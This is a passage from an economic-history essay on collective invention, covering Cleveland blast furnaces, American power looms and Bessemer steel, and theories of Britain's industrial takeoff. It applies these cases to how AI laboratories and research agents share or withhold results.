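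| Conditions | Furnaces built a year | Results each firm can learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm keeps its results secret | 20 | 1 |
| All firms share | 20 | 20 |
| All firms share, with twice as many engineers | 20 | 20 |
| All firms share, with twice as many furnaces | 40 | 40 |

Sharing multiplies the results available to each firm by 20, but it can do this only once. After that, the district gets more results only by building more furnaces. Extra engineers could measure each furnace more carefully, notice patterns that others missed or think of better designs to try next, but they could not add another furnace. The same limit would apply to research agents if chips are the modern counterpart of furnaces.

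Teesside had 29 blast furnaces in 1855 and 89 in 1871, an increase of just under four a year, although firms also rebuilt old ones. James counts 28 firms that entered the district to smelt iron in the 1850s and 1860s. On average, a firm added about two furnaces in those 16 years. A firm that also learned from the others' furnaces had about 60 results to work with instead of two. This roughly thirtyfold increase in evidence coincided with a rise in furnace height of about 2% a year.

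The district must have learned little from many of the 60, because copying a safe design mostly confirms what people already know. Sharing may have encouraged copying, since the first firm to try a taller furnace took the whole risk while the others could wait and learn the result for nothing. If 15 of the 20 firms in the table had copied safe designs, the district would have had only five real experiments a year. The engineers' desire for a reputation would have encouraged experiments, because they could not become famous by building ordinary furnaces.

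Experiments also had to follow one another. Going from 50 to 80 feet in steps of five feet takes six rounds of building, and each round has to wait for results from the one before, which economists of research would call a serial depth of six. Gjers's own works took about 15 months from the start of construction to the lighting of the first furnaces. If we allow another nine months to judge how well a furnace runs, each round takes two years and the whole sequence takes 12 years. Doubling the number of furnaces in each round would not shorten it. The firms could have saved time by building at 60, 70 and 80 feet all at once, but without a theory to guide them, the owners of the taller furnaces would have been risking a great deal of money on a guess.

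Sales of iron, especially for railways, funded all this. Cleveland's firms refined much of their pig iron into malleable iron, and in 1873 more than half of that became rails. In 1871 Cleveland had 116 furnaces standing, and firms were building 25 more. After 1875 no significant new smelting firms entered, although existing firms continued to expand. The district's capacity to experiment therefore depended on demand for iron, regardless of what ideas its engineers had.

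Invention and investment reinforced each other to some extent. Better furnaces made iron cheaper to produce, which made building furnaces more profitable, and each new furnace was another chance to experiment. But firms needed buyers for the additional iron, so they could not keep building furnaces just to learn what height worked best.

### How important was collective invention?

Allen suggested that collective invention was "probably the most important source of inventions" under nineteenth-century conditions. Bessen and Nuvolari describe this as speculation in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, which is fair because Allen's claim covers a century and he had studied only one industry in one district.

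It is worth taking seriously because few firms had research laboratories, and much of the century's progress came from small improvements. The historian David Landes, whom Nuvolari quotes, thought these were probably more important in the long run than the famous inventions. Patents also covered only a minority of new technology. Petra Moser studied the inventions shown at London's Crystal Palace exhibition in 1851 and found that American machinery had the highest patenting rate of any industry, at 36.4%.

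But an unpatented invention was not necessarily shared, because its owner could keep it secret or profit from having it first. To support Allen's claim, historians would need to know what proportion of unpatented inventions came from firms that told their rivals about them. Historians have found more cases of such sharing since 1983, but according to Bessen and Nuvolari, most were limited to a particular place and period.

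It is also unclear how much sharing sped up progress in Cleveland. Schneider thought the effect was large. He told the committee that secretive districts seldom advanced quickly, and cited Cleveland's rise as proof of the benefits of openness. The district's output grew from 275,000 tons in 1854 to 2 million in 1873, or about 11% a year. But Cleveland also had a huge new supply of ore, coal nearby and a railway to the coast. James argues that an established network of Quaker businessmen in Darlington was also important, and treats the sharing of furnace technology as one of several advantages that built up as firms clustered in the area.

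Cleveland had hardly any furnaces before 1850, so there is no earlier period of secrecy to compare against. A comparison with a secretive district would work only if that district had similar ore, fuel and demand. The case is therefore much better evidence of how shared experiments accumulate than of how much they sped up improvements to the furnaces.

The ironmasters also seem to have been approaching the limits of what they could gain from taller furnaces and hotter blast. Bell concluded that a blast hotter than 1,700°F would not pay. Turner later thought this too pessimistic, given how good firebrick stoves had become, but agreed that a limit existed, because a furnace always needs some carbon to remove the oxygen from the ore. By the end of the 1870s, new ways of making steel were threatening the market for Cleveland's iron, a problem that better blast furnaces could not solve.

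## When rivals share and when they stop, from power looms to AI laboratories

Sharing faded gradually in Cornwall as copper mining declined. It ended much more abruptly in two American industries, power weaving and Bessemer steel, although the firms were still profitable. Both American cases help explain when competitors have a reason to share and when they lose it.

### Power weaving, 1817–1833

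A power loom used a waterwheel or steam engine to drive the parts that weavers had moved by hand. William Gilmour, a mechanic who had worked with textile machinery in Scotland, designed the loom that came to dominate American cotton mills. He had it running by 1817 and did not patent it. According to Bessen and Nuvolari, Gilmour let another mechanic, David Wilkinson, have the drawings for $10, and the mill owner who had ordered the loom encouraged other manufacturers to use it. Gilmour and Wilkinson went into business building machinery for those manufacturers, who also collected $1,500 to reward Gilmour.

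The Boston Manufacturing Company started with the opposite policy, patenting a loom in 1815 and charging other mills $15 a loom for a licence. A loom weaving cloth in its own mill earned more than $200 a year. Between 1817 and 1823 the company took in about $8,000 from patent licences and paid its shareholders $718,000 in dividends. Bessen and Nuvolari calculate that the royalty was less than 1% of the profit a loom could be expected to earn. The company's mechanics made it more money by building looms for its own use than by equipping customers, so in 1823 it stopped selling licences to outsiders. Its chief mechanic, Paul Moody, took out no patents after 1821, and his later improvements spread quickly through the industry.

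By 1835 a weaver at the Lawrence Company needed 8.3 minutes to make a yard of coarse cloth, compared with 39.6 minutes on a handloom. This 79% saving overstates what sharing achieved, because a yard already took only 15.9 minutes on the Boston company's looms in 1819, and the original power loom came largely from Britain. Between 1819 and 1835, output per hour of labour rose by about 4% a year, a little more slowly than the duty of the best Cornish engines after 1811.

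Some of this improvement came from a patented device, Ira Draper's loom temple, which kept the edges of the cloth straight and saved about three minutes a yard. That is only a tenth of the time saved since the handloom, but it could be as much as two-fifths of the time saved after 1819, depending on when the mills installed it.

By 1833 power looms had driven handloom weaving and British imports out of the American market for coarse cloth. Production had grown 17% a year over the previous nine years, but grew only 5% a year afterwards. Loom patents rose sharply at about the same time, and a statistical test puts the break in 1833. Inventors patented the significant improvements of the 1840s and 1850s. Manufacturers still exchanged some knowledge at trade meetings, but no longer gave away their designs.

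### Bessemer steel, 1867–1877

Henry Bessemer's process, patented in Britain in 1855, made steel by blowing air through molten iron. American railways wanted steel rails because they lasted much longer than iron ones. Two groups held American patents that blocked each other, and in 1866 they pooled them. The pool licensed other firms for $5,000 plus about $5 per ton of steel. A licence came with plans for a plant and the right to send two people to train at the pool's works in Troy, New York. In return, licensees had to open their plants to the pool.

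The mills' leading engineers also met often, and technical staff moved from one mill to another. John Fritz, one of the engineers, recalled, "What each of us knew was common to all." Alexander Holley, who had acquired the American rights to Bessemer's patents for his partners, wrote 15 to 20 technical reports for licensees between 1874 and 1877. But firms outside the pool had no right to any of this knowledge, so the arrangement was more like a club than the sharing in Cornwall or Cleveland.

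The price of a ton of steel rail, minus the price of pig iron, fell 78% from $122 in 1867 to $27 in 1877, or about 14% a year. Not all of this fall came from technical progress. American prices in general were falling after the Civil War. The mills had also at first charged just under the price of imported British rail, so prices could fall even if costs didn't. Production grew too. The Pennsylvania Steel Company made about 1,000 tons in 1867 and nearly 84,000 in 1878, and larger mills would probably have been cheaper to run even if their engineers had never met. As in Cleveland, there was no earlier period of secrecy to compare against.

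In 1877 American Bessemer steel made up more than half of the country's rail market for the first time. That year the mills formed a new pool around the patents still in force, restricted their use to existing producers and stopped advertising for members. Their extensive sharing also ended. The new patents kept out few competitors, and the industry turned to mergers, which eventually produced U.S. Steel.

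### Why sharing can cost nothing

Allen was puzzled that the Cleveland ironmasters shared improvements that could lower the price of their own iron. Bessen and Nuvolari argue that sharing doesn't reduce an inventor's profit as long as an older, costlier technology still supplies part of the market and output from the new one is limited.

Suppose handloom cloth costs 20 cents a yard to make, and customers buy 10 million yards a year. Two power mills, A and B, can make it for 12 cents, but each can produce only a million yards. Handlooms supply the other 8 million, so the price stays at 20 cents. Mill A then finds a way to cut its cost to 10 cents.

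A earns 10 cents on each of its million yards, or $100,000, whether or not it tells B about the improvement, because B cannot make more cloth and handlooms still set the price. Telling B raises B's profit from $80,000 to $100,000. If B later in return shares an improvement that saves another 2 cents a yard, A gains $20,000.

Now suppose that, some years later, power mills can supply the whole market. Competition has pushed the price down to 12 cents, and the handloom weavers have left the market. If A discovers its improvement now and can expand freely, it can charge just under 12 cents and sell all 10 million yards, for a profit of nearly $200,000. If it shares the improvement with everyone, the price falls to 10 cents and A makes no profit.

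| Stage | A's profit if it keeps the secret | A's profit if it shares |
|---|---|---|
| Handlooms still set the price | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Power mills supply the whole market | nearly $200,000 | $0 |

Even in the first stage, sharing may not be A's best choice. A could patent the improvement and license it to B. If they split B's saving of 2 cents a yard equally, A would gain $10,000 a year. Bessen and Nuvolari reply that negotiating licences can cost more than it is worth, especially when both firms expect to make a long series of improvements.

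In both American cases, the limit on the new technology was a shortage of people with practical skill. Gilmour could not make his loom work until a weaver who had used English looms showed him how. Holley's biographer, Jeanne McHugh, counted him among "three or four men in America" who could build and run a Bessemer plant. The one mill that did not use a Holley design soon failed.

Sharing also helped remove this limit. The older Bessemer mills trained managers for the new ones, and each new mill hastened the end of high prices. The simple model omits this effect because it treats capacity as fixed regardless of what firms share.

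The timing in weaving and steel fits the model well, but Bessen and Nuvolari chose cases where firms shared. A harder test would be to find industries where old and new technologies coexisted for years and see how often firms kept their secrets anyway.

### How sharing begins and ends

Meyer's *Episodes of Collective Invention* focuses more on the people involved. He studied American steel from 1866 to 1885 and personal computers from 1975 to 1985. In his account, an episode begins with an invention or a change in legal restrictions. Hobbyists and new firms experiment with practical uses of the technology and share their results through a social network. Members of the network then create a new industry or change an existing one. If the new firms keep their research secret, the network disappears.

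Meyer describes this with a search model, in which each experiment is like a draw from a large pool of possible designs, and a firm keeps drawing as long as it expects the next result to be worth the cost. As in Cleveland, people who share their results learn from many more experiments than they pay for. Besides profit-seeking firms, Meyer includes independent hobbyists and consultants, who may have reasons to experiment and talk even when they have nothing to sell. His steel episode ends eight years later than Bessen and Nuvolari's, which suggests 1877 was a less definite ending than it looks.

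The aeroplane followed a similar course. *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* (Meyer, 2013) describes experimenters who exchanged results through publications, clubs, letters and visits, and who treated patents before 1900 more like publications than property. According to WIPO's *The role of patents in the history of aviation*, the Wright brothers withdrew from this community when they realised their invention could work and had commercial potential. They applied for a patent in 1903. Octave Chanute, whose design they had relied on, criticised them for refusing to share with the community after learning from it.

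Meyer (2025), in *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918*, finds that other firms did not generally collect aviation patents until the First World War, when companies filed a quarter of them. He also notes that economists have done little to model the change from open experimentation to an industry.

The cotton mills shared while their profits were highest, but the Wrights stopped sharing as soon as they saw a chance of profit. The difference may have arisen because the mills competed mainly with handlooms and imports. Aeroplanes had no close substitute, so their makers could expect to compete mainly with one another.

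### What AI laboratories share and withhold

AI companies still publish a great deal. Google DeepMind had more than 175 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, according to the essay *If Research Is Truly Useful, Why Not Keep It Secret?* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek published the design of multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs while it runs. But a count of papers doesn't show what the companies chose not to publish.

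Meta has become more secretive. Talisman reports in *When the Commons Disappears* that Meta introduced new restrictions on publishing in 2025, and that its best-known AI scientist, Yann LeCun, left that November. Meta had let anyone download its Llama models, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's Muse Spark model from April 2026 as available only through an online interface.

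Releasing a model's weights lets other people run and modify it, but doesn't tell them how to train one. It is more like selling a loom than sharing the drawings. The nonprofit laboratory Ai2 also releases its training data and code, as its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) explains. Most companies that release weights share less, and some release only their weaker models. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched GPT-5, whose weights it kept private. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, the open model scores 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. Von Hippel suspected that the Cleveland ironmasters gave away only their less valuable knowledge, and OpenAI's release would fit that pattern.

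Some of the largest open releases come from Chinese companies. In July 2026, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the investor Tunguz notes. The same month, Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) defended open weights by comparing them to open-source software, which it says created a shared foundation of knowledge. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counts 235 companies among the signatories and thinks the letter was meant to discourage the US government from restricting open models.

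Many of the signatories would profit from open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips. The Cleveland ironmasters who owned ore mines had a similar reason to want their competitors' furnaces to improve. Anthropic is more sceptical of releasing the most capable models because a company cannot withdraw or update weights that people have already downloaded, a safety reason for secrecy that the ironmasters did not have.

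Knowledge also moves without a company's permission. Staff take what they know to their next job, as John Gjers did in Cleveland. The newsletter Interconnects noted heavy turnover in 2026 at laboratories that release open models, although it is hard to tell how much useful knowledge moved with them. Competitors can also train their own models on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation. Axios reports that US officials have accused Chinese companies of copying leading American models, but the accusation doesn't establish how much those companies gained.

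The best available clue to how fast this spreads is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives several estimates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives another using a different index, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks.

| Comparison | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability, October 2025 | about 3 months |
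| Epoch AI, general capability, January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.4, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The lag on private benchmarks is probably more accurate, since developers cannot prepare their models for questions they have never seen. But even this lag does not measure how fast methods spread, because a company might match a competitor's score by copying its method, finding another one or using more chips. The lags suggest that secrecy keeps the leaders a few months to a year ahead in general capability. If the leaders published everything, the companies behind them might catch up by about that much, but only once.

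### Which stage AI is in

AI could still be at the stage when rivals lose little by sharing, with human workers in the place of the handlooms. AI can do some tasks for much less than a person would charge, so human wages may keep the price of that work high. Computing capacity is also short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. If Bessen and Nuvolari's model applied directly, a laboratory could share an improvement without losing much profit.

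But sharing can do more harm to a company in AI than in weaving. Many customers can switch quickly from one company's model to another's, so laboratories compete with one another as well as with human workers. Better methods also increase a laboratory's capacity, whereas in the example of the two mills, B could not make more cloth after learning A's improvement. A laboratory that learns to answer questions with half the computing power can serve twice as many customers on the same chips, or use the spare chips for research. Telling a rival about such an improvement could therefore hurt a laboratory even while chips are scarce.

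The leaders may also expect little in return. Bessen and Nuvolari observe that inventors who shared without an immediate return often did so only within a well-defined community, where they could reasonably expect others to reciprocate. Google published the transformer and much of the other research behind modern AI. Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, is frustrated that competitors used this work without contributing back, according to the summary site Frontier Voices. *Innovation and Strategic Network Formation* (Dasaratha, 2023) models firms that create technologies by combining ideas and must choose between secrecy, which protects what they know, and openness, which helps them learn from others. A laboratory at the frontier has more to protect and probably less to learn from others.

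The leading laboratories therefore resemble the weaving industry after 1833 more than the industry before it, while some of the companies trailing them still take part in something like collective invention. But trailing companies do not always share. Alibaba has released the weights of many Qwen models, but in March 2026 it offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an online interface, though the model scored seven points below GPT-5.4 on Epoch AI's index.

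This comparison is uncertain because secrecy alone doesn't show which stage the AI industry has reached. Companies may withhold a model for safety reasons or because they expect fierce competition later. Profit margins would be better evidence. American machine shops sold textile machinery for about 50% above direct costs around 1820, but for only 5–10% above by the late 1830s. A similar fall in AI companies' profit margins on each task would suggest that the stage when companies lose little by sharing had ended.

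### Sharing inside one laboratory

Research agents inside one laboratory don't face this problem. Copies of a model have no profits to protect, and the company owns whatever they discover, so it can give every agent access to all the others' results. The company might still restrict access for security, and training that rewarded agents only for their own results could discourage them from helping one another.

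The copies also have the same skills, which would ease the kind of shortage of trained people that held back power looms and steel mills. But a thousand engineers as skilled as Holley would soon have run out of steel mills to build, and a thousand agents could likewise run out of chips.

### Researchers already share

The historical cases probably overstate how much research agents would gain from sharing. A Cleveland firm that learned from its neighbours had about 60 furnaces to study instead of two. Human AI researchers, by contrast, already read one another's papers, use one another's code and download open models, and colleagues at the same company can share even more. Applying the whole historical gain to agents would therefore count benefits that AI research already has.

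Suppose 20 teams each produce one result a month. If each team can already see half of the others' results, it learns from 10.5 results a month, including its own. Full sharing would raise that to 20, which is less than double.

| Share of others' results already visible | Results each team learns from | Increase from full sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20 times |
| 25% | 5.75 | 3.5 times |
| 50% | 10.5 | 1.9 times |
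| 80% | 16.2 | 1.2 times |

These are increases in the evidence available, not in the pace of progress, and they apply only to teams that can share with one another. An agent at one company has no more access to a competitor's secret results than a human researcher does. If five laboratories try the same bad idea, all five will waste effort on it, however well the agents within each laboratory communicate.

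Researchers share less than the number of papers suggests. A paper usually focuses on what worked and leaves out most of the failed runs, the settings the team tried first and its reasons for abandoning other approaches. AI agents can pass on all of this, including full experiment logs and the context for each decision. Human colleagues could exchange the same records but would not have time to read thousands of them.

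The value of sharing failures depends on how often researchers repeat them. Suppose 80% of a laboratory's runs fail, and a quarter of those failures repeat something another team has already tried. Avoiding every repeat would save 20% of the runs, so the same chips could produce 1.25 times as many new results. Sharing could double the number of new results only if more than 60% of the failures were repeats. Trials of agents that share their results can measure how much repetition sharing avoids.

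Failed runs can also mislead. If an experiment fails because of a software bug, an agent that sees only the poor result may reject a good idea. A full log makes the bug easier to find. But if every agent reads the same logs and draws the same wrong conclusion, they may all abandon the idea. Cornish engineers had a reason to try risky designs, because a record duty could make their reputation. A laboratory would instead have to assign some agents to keep testing ideas that the others had given up on.

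## How historians explain industrial takeoff

Steam engines, blast furnaces and looms were part of the Industrial Revolution, which took place in Britain between about the 1770s and the middle of the nineteenth century. Factories and machines spread, and output began to grow year after year. Inventors in several trades shared what they knew during this period, which may have caused some of the growth. But the growth may also have had other causes and encouraged sharing, since a richer country could support more engineers, journals and learned societies.

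### Fast industries in a slow economy

Historians usually measure Britain's lead against France. Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann (2026), in *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution*, calculate that British industrial production grew 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points a year faster than French production between 1815 and the 1860s. Income per person rose much more slowly than industrial production, partly because Britain's population was growing fast. English income per person grew 0.47% a year between 1780 and 1850, about 39% in total, while French income per person grew 0.30% a year.

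Older histories described technology accelerating sharply across many industries. In 1992 the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley argued that productivity in the whole economy, its output for a given amount of labour and capital, had improved much more slowly than that. According to Nuvolari, they found the gains in a few modernised sectors. An industry can improve quickly while the national average barely rises. For example, if sectors that make up a tenth of the economy improve by 4% a year, nearly as fast as the best Cornish engines after 1811, and the rest don't improve at all, the whole economy improves by only 0.4% a year.

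This finding makes broad explanations harder to defend. If cheaper knowledge or an inventive culture reached the whole country, it should have helped shoemakers as well as cotton spinners. Historians also have to explain why a few industries took off first.

### Mokyr's Industrial Enlightenment

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, thinks growth lasted because useful knowledge became easier to find and apply. In *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth* (2005), he traces this to a seventeenth-century programme, inspired by Francis Bacon, to expand useful knowledge and apply science to technical problems. In the eighteenth century, scientific societies, journals, encyclopedias and public lectures put the programme into practice. Mokyr calls the result the Industrial Enlightenment.

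Mokyr divides useful knowledge into propositional knowledge (why something works) and prescriptive knowledge (how to do it). A dyer may have a recipe that fixes a colour in wool without knowing why it needs alum. A chemist who knows why can suggest a cheaper substitute, and a failed batch can give the chemist a new problem to study. In Mokyr's account, earlier bursts of invention died out because craftsmen had recipes but too little understanding of why they worked. Regular contact between craftsmen and scientists made both more productive, and progress could then sustain itself.

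In this theory, the cost of accessing knowledge matters as much as the amount of it. An idea that exists only in a letter in Edinburgh does not help a potter in Staffordshire. Access costs include the price of a book, the fee for an apprenticeship and the time it takes to find the right person to ask.

A thesis by Koschnick uses text analysis to look for feedback between theoretical and practical knowledge. The signs of feedback strengthened continuously throughout the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. This fits Mokyr's theory, but it doesn't explain why growth took off in the late eighteenth century rather than 50 years earlier.

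Cornwall doesn't fit this explanation well, because its engineers kept improving their engines for 30 years by comparing results, without a sound theory of heat.

### The *Encyclopédie* and French cities

In *Human Capital and Industrialization*, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014) tested whether educated elites helped French cities grow. They used sales of the *Encyclopédie*, a survey of science and crafts edited by Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert, to find these elites. Joseph Duplain, one of its publishers, secretly kept a list of subscriptions to the cheaper edition of 1777–79, which cost a carpenter about 26 weeks' wages. The list includes 7,081 subscriptions in France. Squicciarini and Voigtländer divided each city's subscriptions by its 1750 population, then compared this density with city growth across 193 cities, 108 of which had no subscribers.

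Cities with subscribers grew by roughly 67% between 1750 and 1850, and cities without them by roughly 30%. Part of the gap arose because large cities were more likely to have at least one subscriber. Comparing cities of similar size, and in some versions similar location, reduces the advantage to about 16–28% over the century.

City growth also rose with the number of subscribers per person. Among cities with subscribers, one at the 75th percentile on this measure ended the century about 35% larger than a comparable city with none, which is about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. In a version of the analysis that separates the two effects, about a third of the advantage came from having any subscribers and the rest from having more of them per person.

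Several checks suggest that the connection had to do with technology. Subscriber density did not predict growth between 1700 and 1750, before France began to industrialise. Literacy was associated with higher incomes but not faster growth, and a city's overall book purchases did not predict growth either. Squicciarini and Voigtländer also analysed a survey of more than 14,000 firms from 1839–47, using wages as a rough measure of productivity. In older industries, productivity was 2–8% higher in districts with very many subscribers than in districts with none. In innovative industries such as textiles, the difference was a further 10–14%.

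Duplain's list dates from almost 30 years after the growth period begins, so people in some cities may have bought encyclopedias because those cities were already growing. Squicciarini and Voigtländer therefore repeated the analysis using scientific societies founded before 1750 and found a similar pattern. They still don't claim that educated elites were the underlying cause. Whatever attracted such people to a city may also have attracted industry, and many subscribers had money to invest as well as an interest in science. Noble families without subscribers were not associated with faster growth, which suggests that wealth was not the whole explanation.

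Subscribers were an educated class more than a community of inventors. In Besançon, where a list of 137 names survives, half were clergy or nobles and only 17% were professionals, merchants or manufacturers, though some of the nobles also ran businesses. France also adopted much of its new technology from Britain at first. The study is therefore better evidence that density helped people use inventions than that it helped people make them. In another thesis, Rosenberger uses differences in local booksellers' access to the publishers to argue that the encyclopedias themselves made cities grow.

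### Libraries, lodges and British inventors

The closest test for invention itself comes from Britain. In *Mind over matter*, Dowey (2017) mapped what he calls "Knowledge Access Institutions", such as scientific societies, mechanics' institutes, public libraries and masonic lodges. He compared them with British patents from 1700 to 1852 and with exhibits at the Great Exhibition of 1851, where inventors could show work they had not patented. Places with more of these institutions produced more inventions.

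Galofré-Vilà (2023), in *The Diffusion of Knowledge during the British Industrial Revolution*, did a similar analysis by county. A standard deviation measures how much counties typically differ from the average. A county one standard deviation above average in lodges, friendly societies, libraries or booksellers tended to be a third to a half of a standard deviation above average in patents or exhibits.

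Industry may have created the institutions, as writers since Marx and Engels have suggested. Dowey argues that most of the institutions grew out of the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment instead. But Koschnick finds that local industrialisation also increased local education and skills, so industry and institutions probably influenced each other.

It is also unclear what members gained from masonic lodges. Galofré-Vilà points out that these networks let businessmen invest in inventors they knew and trusted, as Matthew Boulton did with James Watt. A county with many lodges might therefore have produced more patents because its inventors could raise money more easily, even if they learned nothing technical at the lodges. Members may also have heard about the Great Exhibition sooner than other inventors. Patent counts would also leave out many of the improvements made in Cornwall, where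 engineers seldom patented their work.

### Dear labour and cheap coal

Robert Allen, the historian of Cleveland's furnaces, attributes Britain's takeoff mainly to prices. British workers were expensive and British coal was cheap, so it paid to develop machines that saved labour and burned coal. A hypothetical machine might save 200 days of work a year and cost £8 a year to own and run. In a country where a day's work costs 12 pence, it saves £10 a year in wages (at 240 pence to the pound) and is worth buying, but in a country where a day's work costs 8 pence, it saves less than £7 and is not. An inventor in the lower-wage country would have no reason to build the machine, even if they knew how.

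Allen's theory is compatible with inventors sharing knowledge, because prices could determine which problems were worth solving while sharing helped inventors solve them. This fits the case of the Cornish engineers, who spent years sharing ways to save expensive coal. The theory also explains why a few industries moved first, since new machines could save much more labour in some trades than in others.

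Some historians of knowledge reject the emphasis on coal. In *The First Knowledge Economy*, Jacob calls it simplistic to argue that Britain industrialised first because it had plenty of coal. Cheap coal could make a steam engine worth running only after someone had invented it.

### Mechanics and watchmakers

In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2020), Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda compared the explanation based on prices with one based on practical skill. They looked at the share of men working in textiles in each of England's 41 counties in 1831. To measure skill before the factories spread, they used the 1851 census to count mechanics and toolmakers aged 60 or over by county of birth. Most of these men had started their apprenticeships in the late 1790s under masters who had trained a generation earlier.

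Mechanical skill, low wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explained 70% of the differences between counties. A county with 10% more skilled men had about 21% more of its workforce in textiles, and one with 10% higher wages had about 44% less. Literacy, local banks and distance from coal did not help predict which counties industrialised.

The skilled men could have moved into these trades because textile mills were already hiring. To deal with this, Kelly and colleagues used the mid-eighteenth-century fee for a watchmaking apprenticeship, which they expected to be lower where metalworkers were plentiful. The results barely changed. This approach works only if the fees had no other connection with textiles, which is hard to verify with 41 counties.

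Other evidence also suggests that skill mattered. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that cotton mills had taken so many of London's clockmakers and instrument makers that ordinary work could hardly get done. A 1799 insurance policy valued one mill's machinery, which it called "clockmaker's work", at £950 and the equipment that powered it at £350. *'The Holy Land of Industrialism'* (Mokyr, 2021) also emphasises engineers, instrument makers and millwrights, because they turned inventors' designs into machines that worked. American mills needed the same skills when William Gilmour was struggling with his loom.

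The result for wages goes against Allen, at least within England, because textiles grew in the low-wage north and declined in the high-wage south. But Allen's argument is about differences between countries, and a low-wage English county might still have had high wages by European standards. Kelly and colleagues reply that unskilled French workers were less productive than English ones, so they were no cheaper to employ, and that highly skilled workers cost less in England.

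Coal also mattered more than its lack of effect on textiles suggests. Early mills used little steam, so they gained little from being near a coalfield. Metal industries did need coal nearby, but they developed on only some coalfields. Over several centuries, cheap heat from coal let Britain build up the metal trades in which its mechanics learned their skills.

The study measures where an industry settled, not how quickly its machines improved. It does show that access to designs was not enough, because someone nearby had to be able to build and repair the machines.

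### Markets, numbers and access

A larger market gives inventors more reason to invent. An inventor who spends £1,000 developing a new machine and earns £1 from each sale needs a thousand buyers to recover the cost. Britain's transport was improving, its colonies bought its ironware, its navy bought instruments and cannon, and its prosperous middle class bought watches. These customers also helped create the skilled workforce, so the effect of demand is hard to separate from the effect of skill.

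France had more people than Britain and therefore more potential inventors. Rosenberger and colleagues tried to estimate whether cheaper access to knowledge could outweigh this advantage. In their model, people who want to invent must first spend some of their time learning a field:

effective research = number of researchers × share of their time left after learning

If a country's 100 researchers spend half their time learning, they do the work of 50 full-time researchers. If better books and learned societies cut their learning time to 40%, the same 100 people do the work of 60.

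Rosenberger and colleagues used about 12,500 British and 11,000 French patents in 123 fields to infer how hard it was to learn in each country. They found that Britain's easier access to knowledge more than made up for its smaller population. They then simulated two economies that started with the same technology but differed in how hard it was to learn.

| Britain's simulated advantage in growth | Early decades | Later |
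|---|---|---|
| Each country keeps its technology to itself | about 1 percentage point a year | about 0.3 after four decades |
| The countries learn from and use each other's technology | about 0.5 | about 0.1 after three decades |

An advantage of 0.5 points would account for about 40–80% of the measured gap in industrial growth, and one of 0.1 points for about 8–17%. Which one applies depends on when the simulation is supposed to begin. The measured gap starts in 1815, so if Britain's transition began in the 1770s, the 0.1-point advantage is probably the relevant one.

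In the model, better access to knowledge would have given Britain only a temporary lead in growth, because countries that keep borrowing each other's technology must end up growing at the same rate. Britain would still keep a higher level of output.

The estimate also assumes that differences in patenting reflect differences in access to knowledge. If expensive labour drew British inventors towards machinery, the model could wrongly attribute their patents to better access to knowledge about machines. As a check, Rosenberger and colleagues counted books in Google's collection. They found relatively more printed material in English than in French on the technologies where they had estimated that Britain had better access. This supports their estimate, although authors also write more about industries that are already thriving.

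Kealey and Ricketts, in *The contribution good as the foundation of the industrial revolution*, expect the number of researchers to have a more sudden effect. They argue that people can use others' research only if they do research themselves, because so much practical knowledge never gets written down. Research is worthwhile when the benefit to each researcher, which rises with the number of researchers, is greater than the cost of taking part. If each colleague is worth £2 a year and taking part costs £100, research becomes worthwhile once there are more than 50 colleagues, and every newcomer then makes it more attractive to the next.

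A threshold like this would explain an abrupt takeoff, but Britain's was gradual. In Kealey and Ricketts's own account, growth in income per person accelerated from about 1650 until about 1920.

### The missing failures

Historians know most about the inventors who succeeded, which can make sharing look more effective than it was. Suppose there are 100 districts where inventors share and 100 where they keep secrets. In each group, 20 districts prosper and 80 fail, so sharing makes no difference. If records survive from 90% of the prosperous districts and 10% of the failures, a historian who studies only the districts that shared will find 18 successes and 8 failures. It will seem that 69% of those districts prospered, when only 20% did.

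According to Kelly and colleagues, the French mechanic Senot devised a screw-cutting lathe a few years before the Englishman Henry Maudslay built his in 1797. French industry did not develop Senot's lathe, and historians know nothing else about Senot, not even a first name. If Senot belonged to a circle of mechanics who showed one another their designs, no record of that circle survives.

Lists of famous inventors have a similar bias. Galofré-Vilà notes that about half the inventors in two well-known lists had ties to Enlightenment societies or publications. But some may be on the lists only because they joined a society or published something.

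Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing places without regard to whether they succeeded. The studies of French cities and English counties did this by including cities without subscribers and counties whose industries declined. But historians chose the individual cases of collective invention, such as Cornwall and Cleveland, because something interesting had happened there.

The first industrial takeoff happened only once, so no such comparison is possible. Britain may not even be the right unit to study, since Mokyr now describes the Industrial Revolution as ultimately a European phenomenon that combined British and Continental ingenuity. A better test would examine how openly inventors shared knowledge during earlier waves of invention in China and the Islamic world, which did not lead to industrialisation.

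### A "horsepower explosion"

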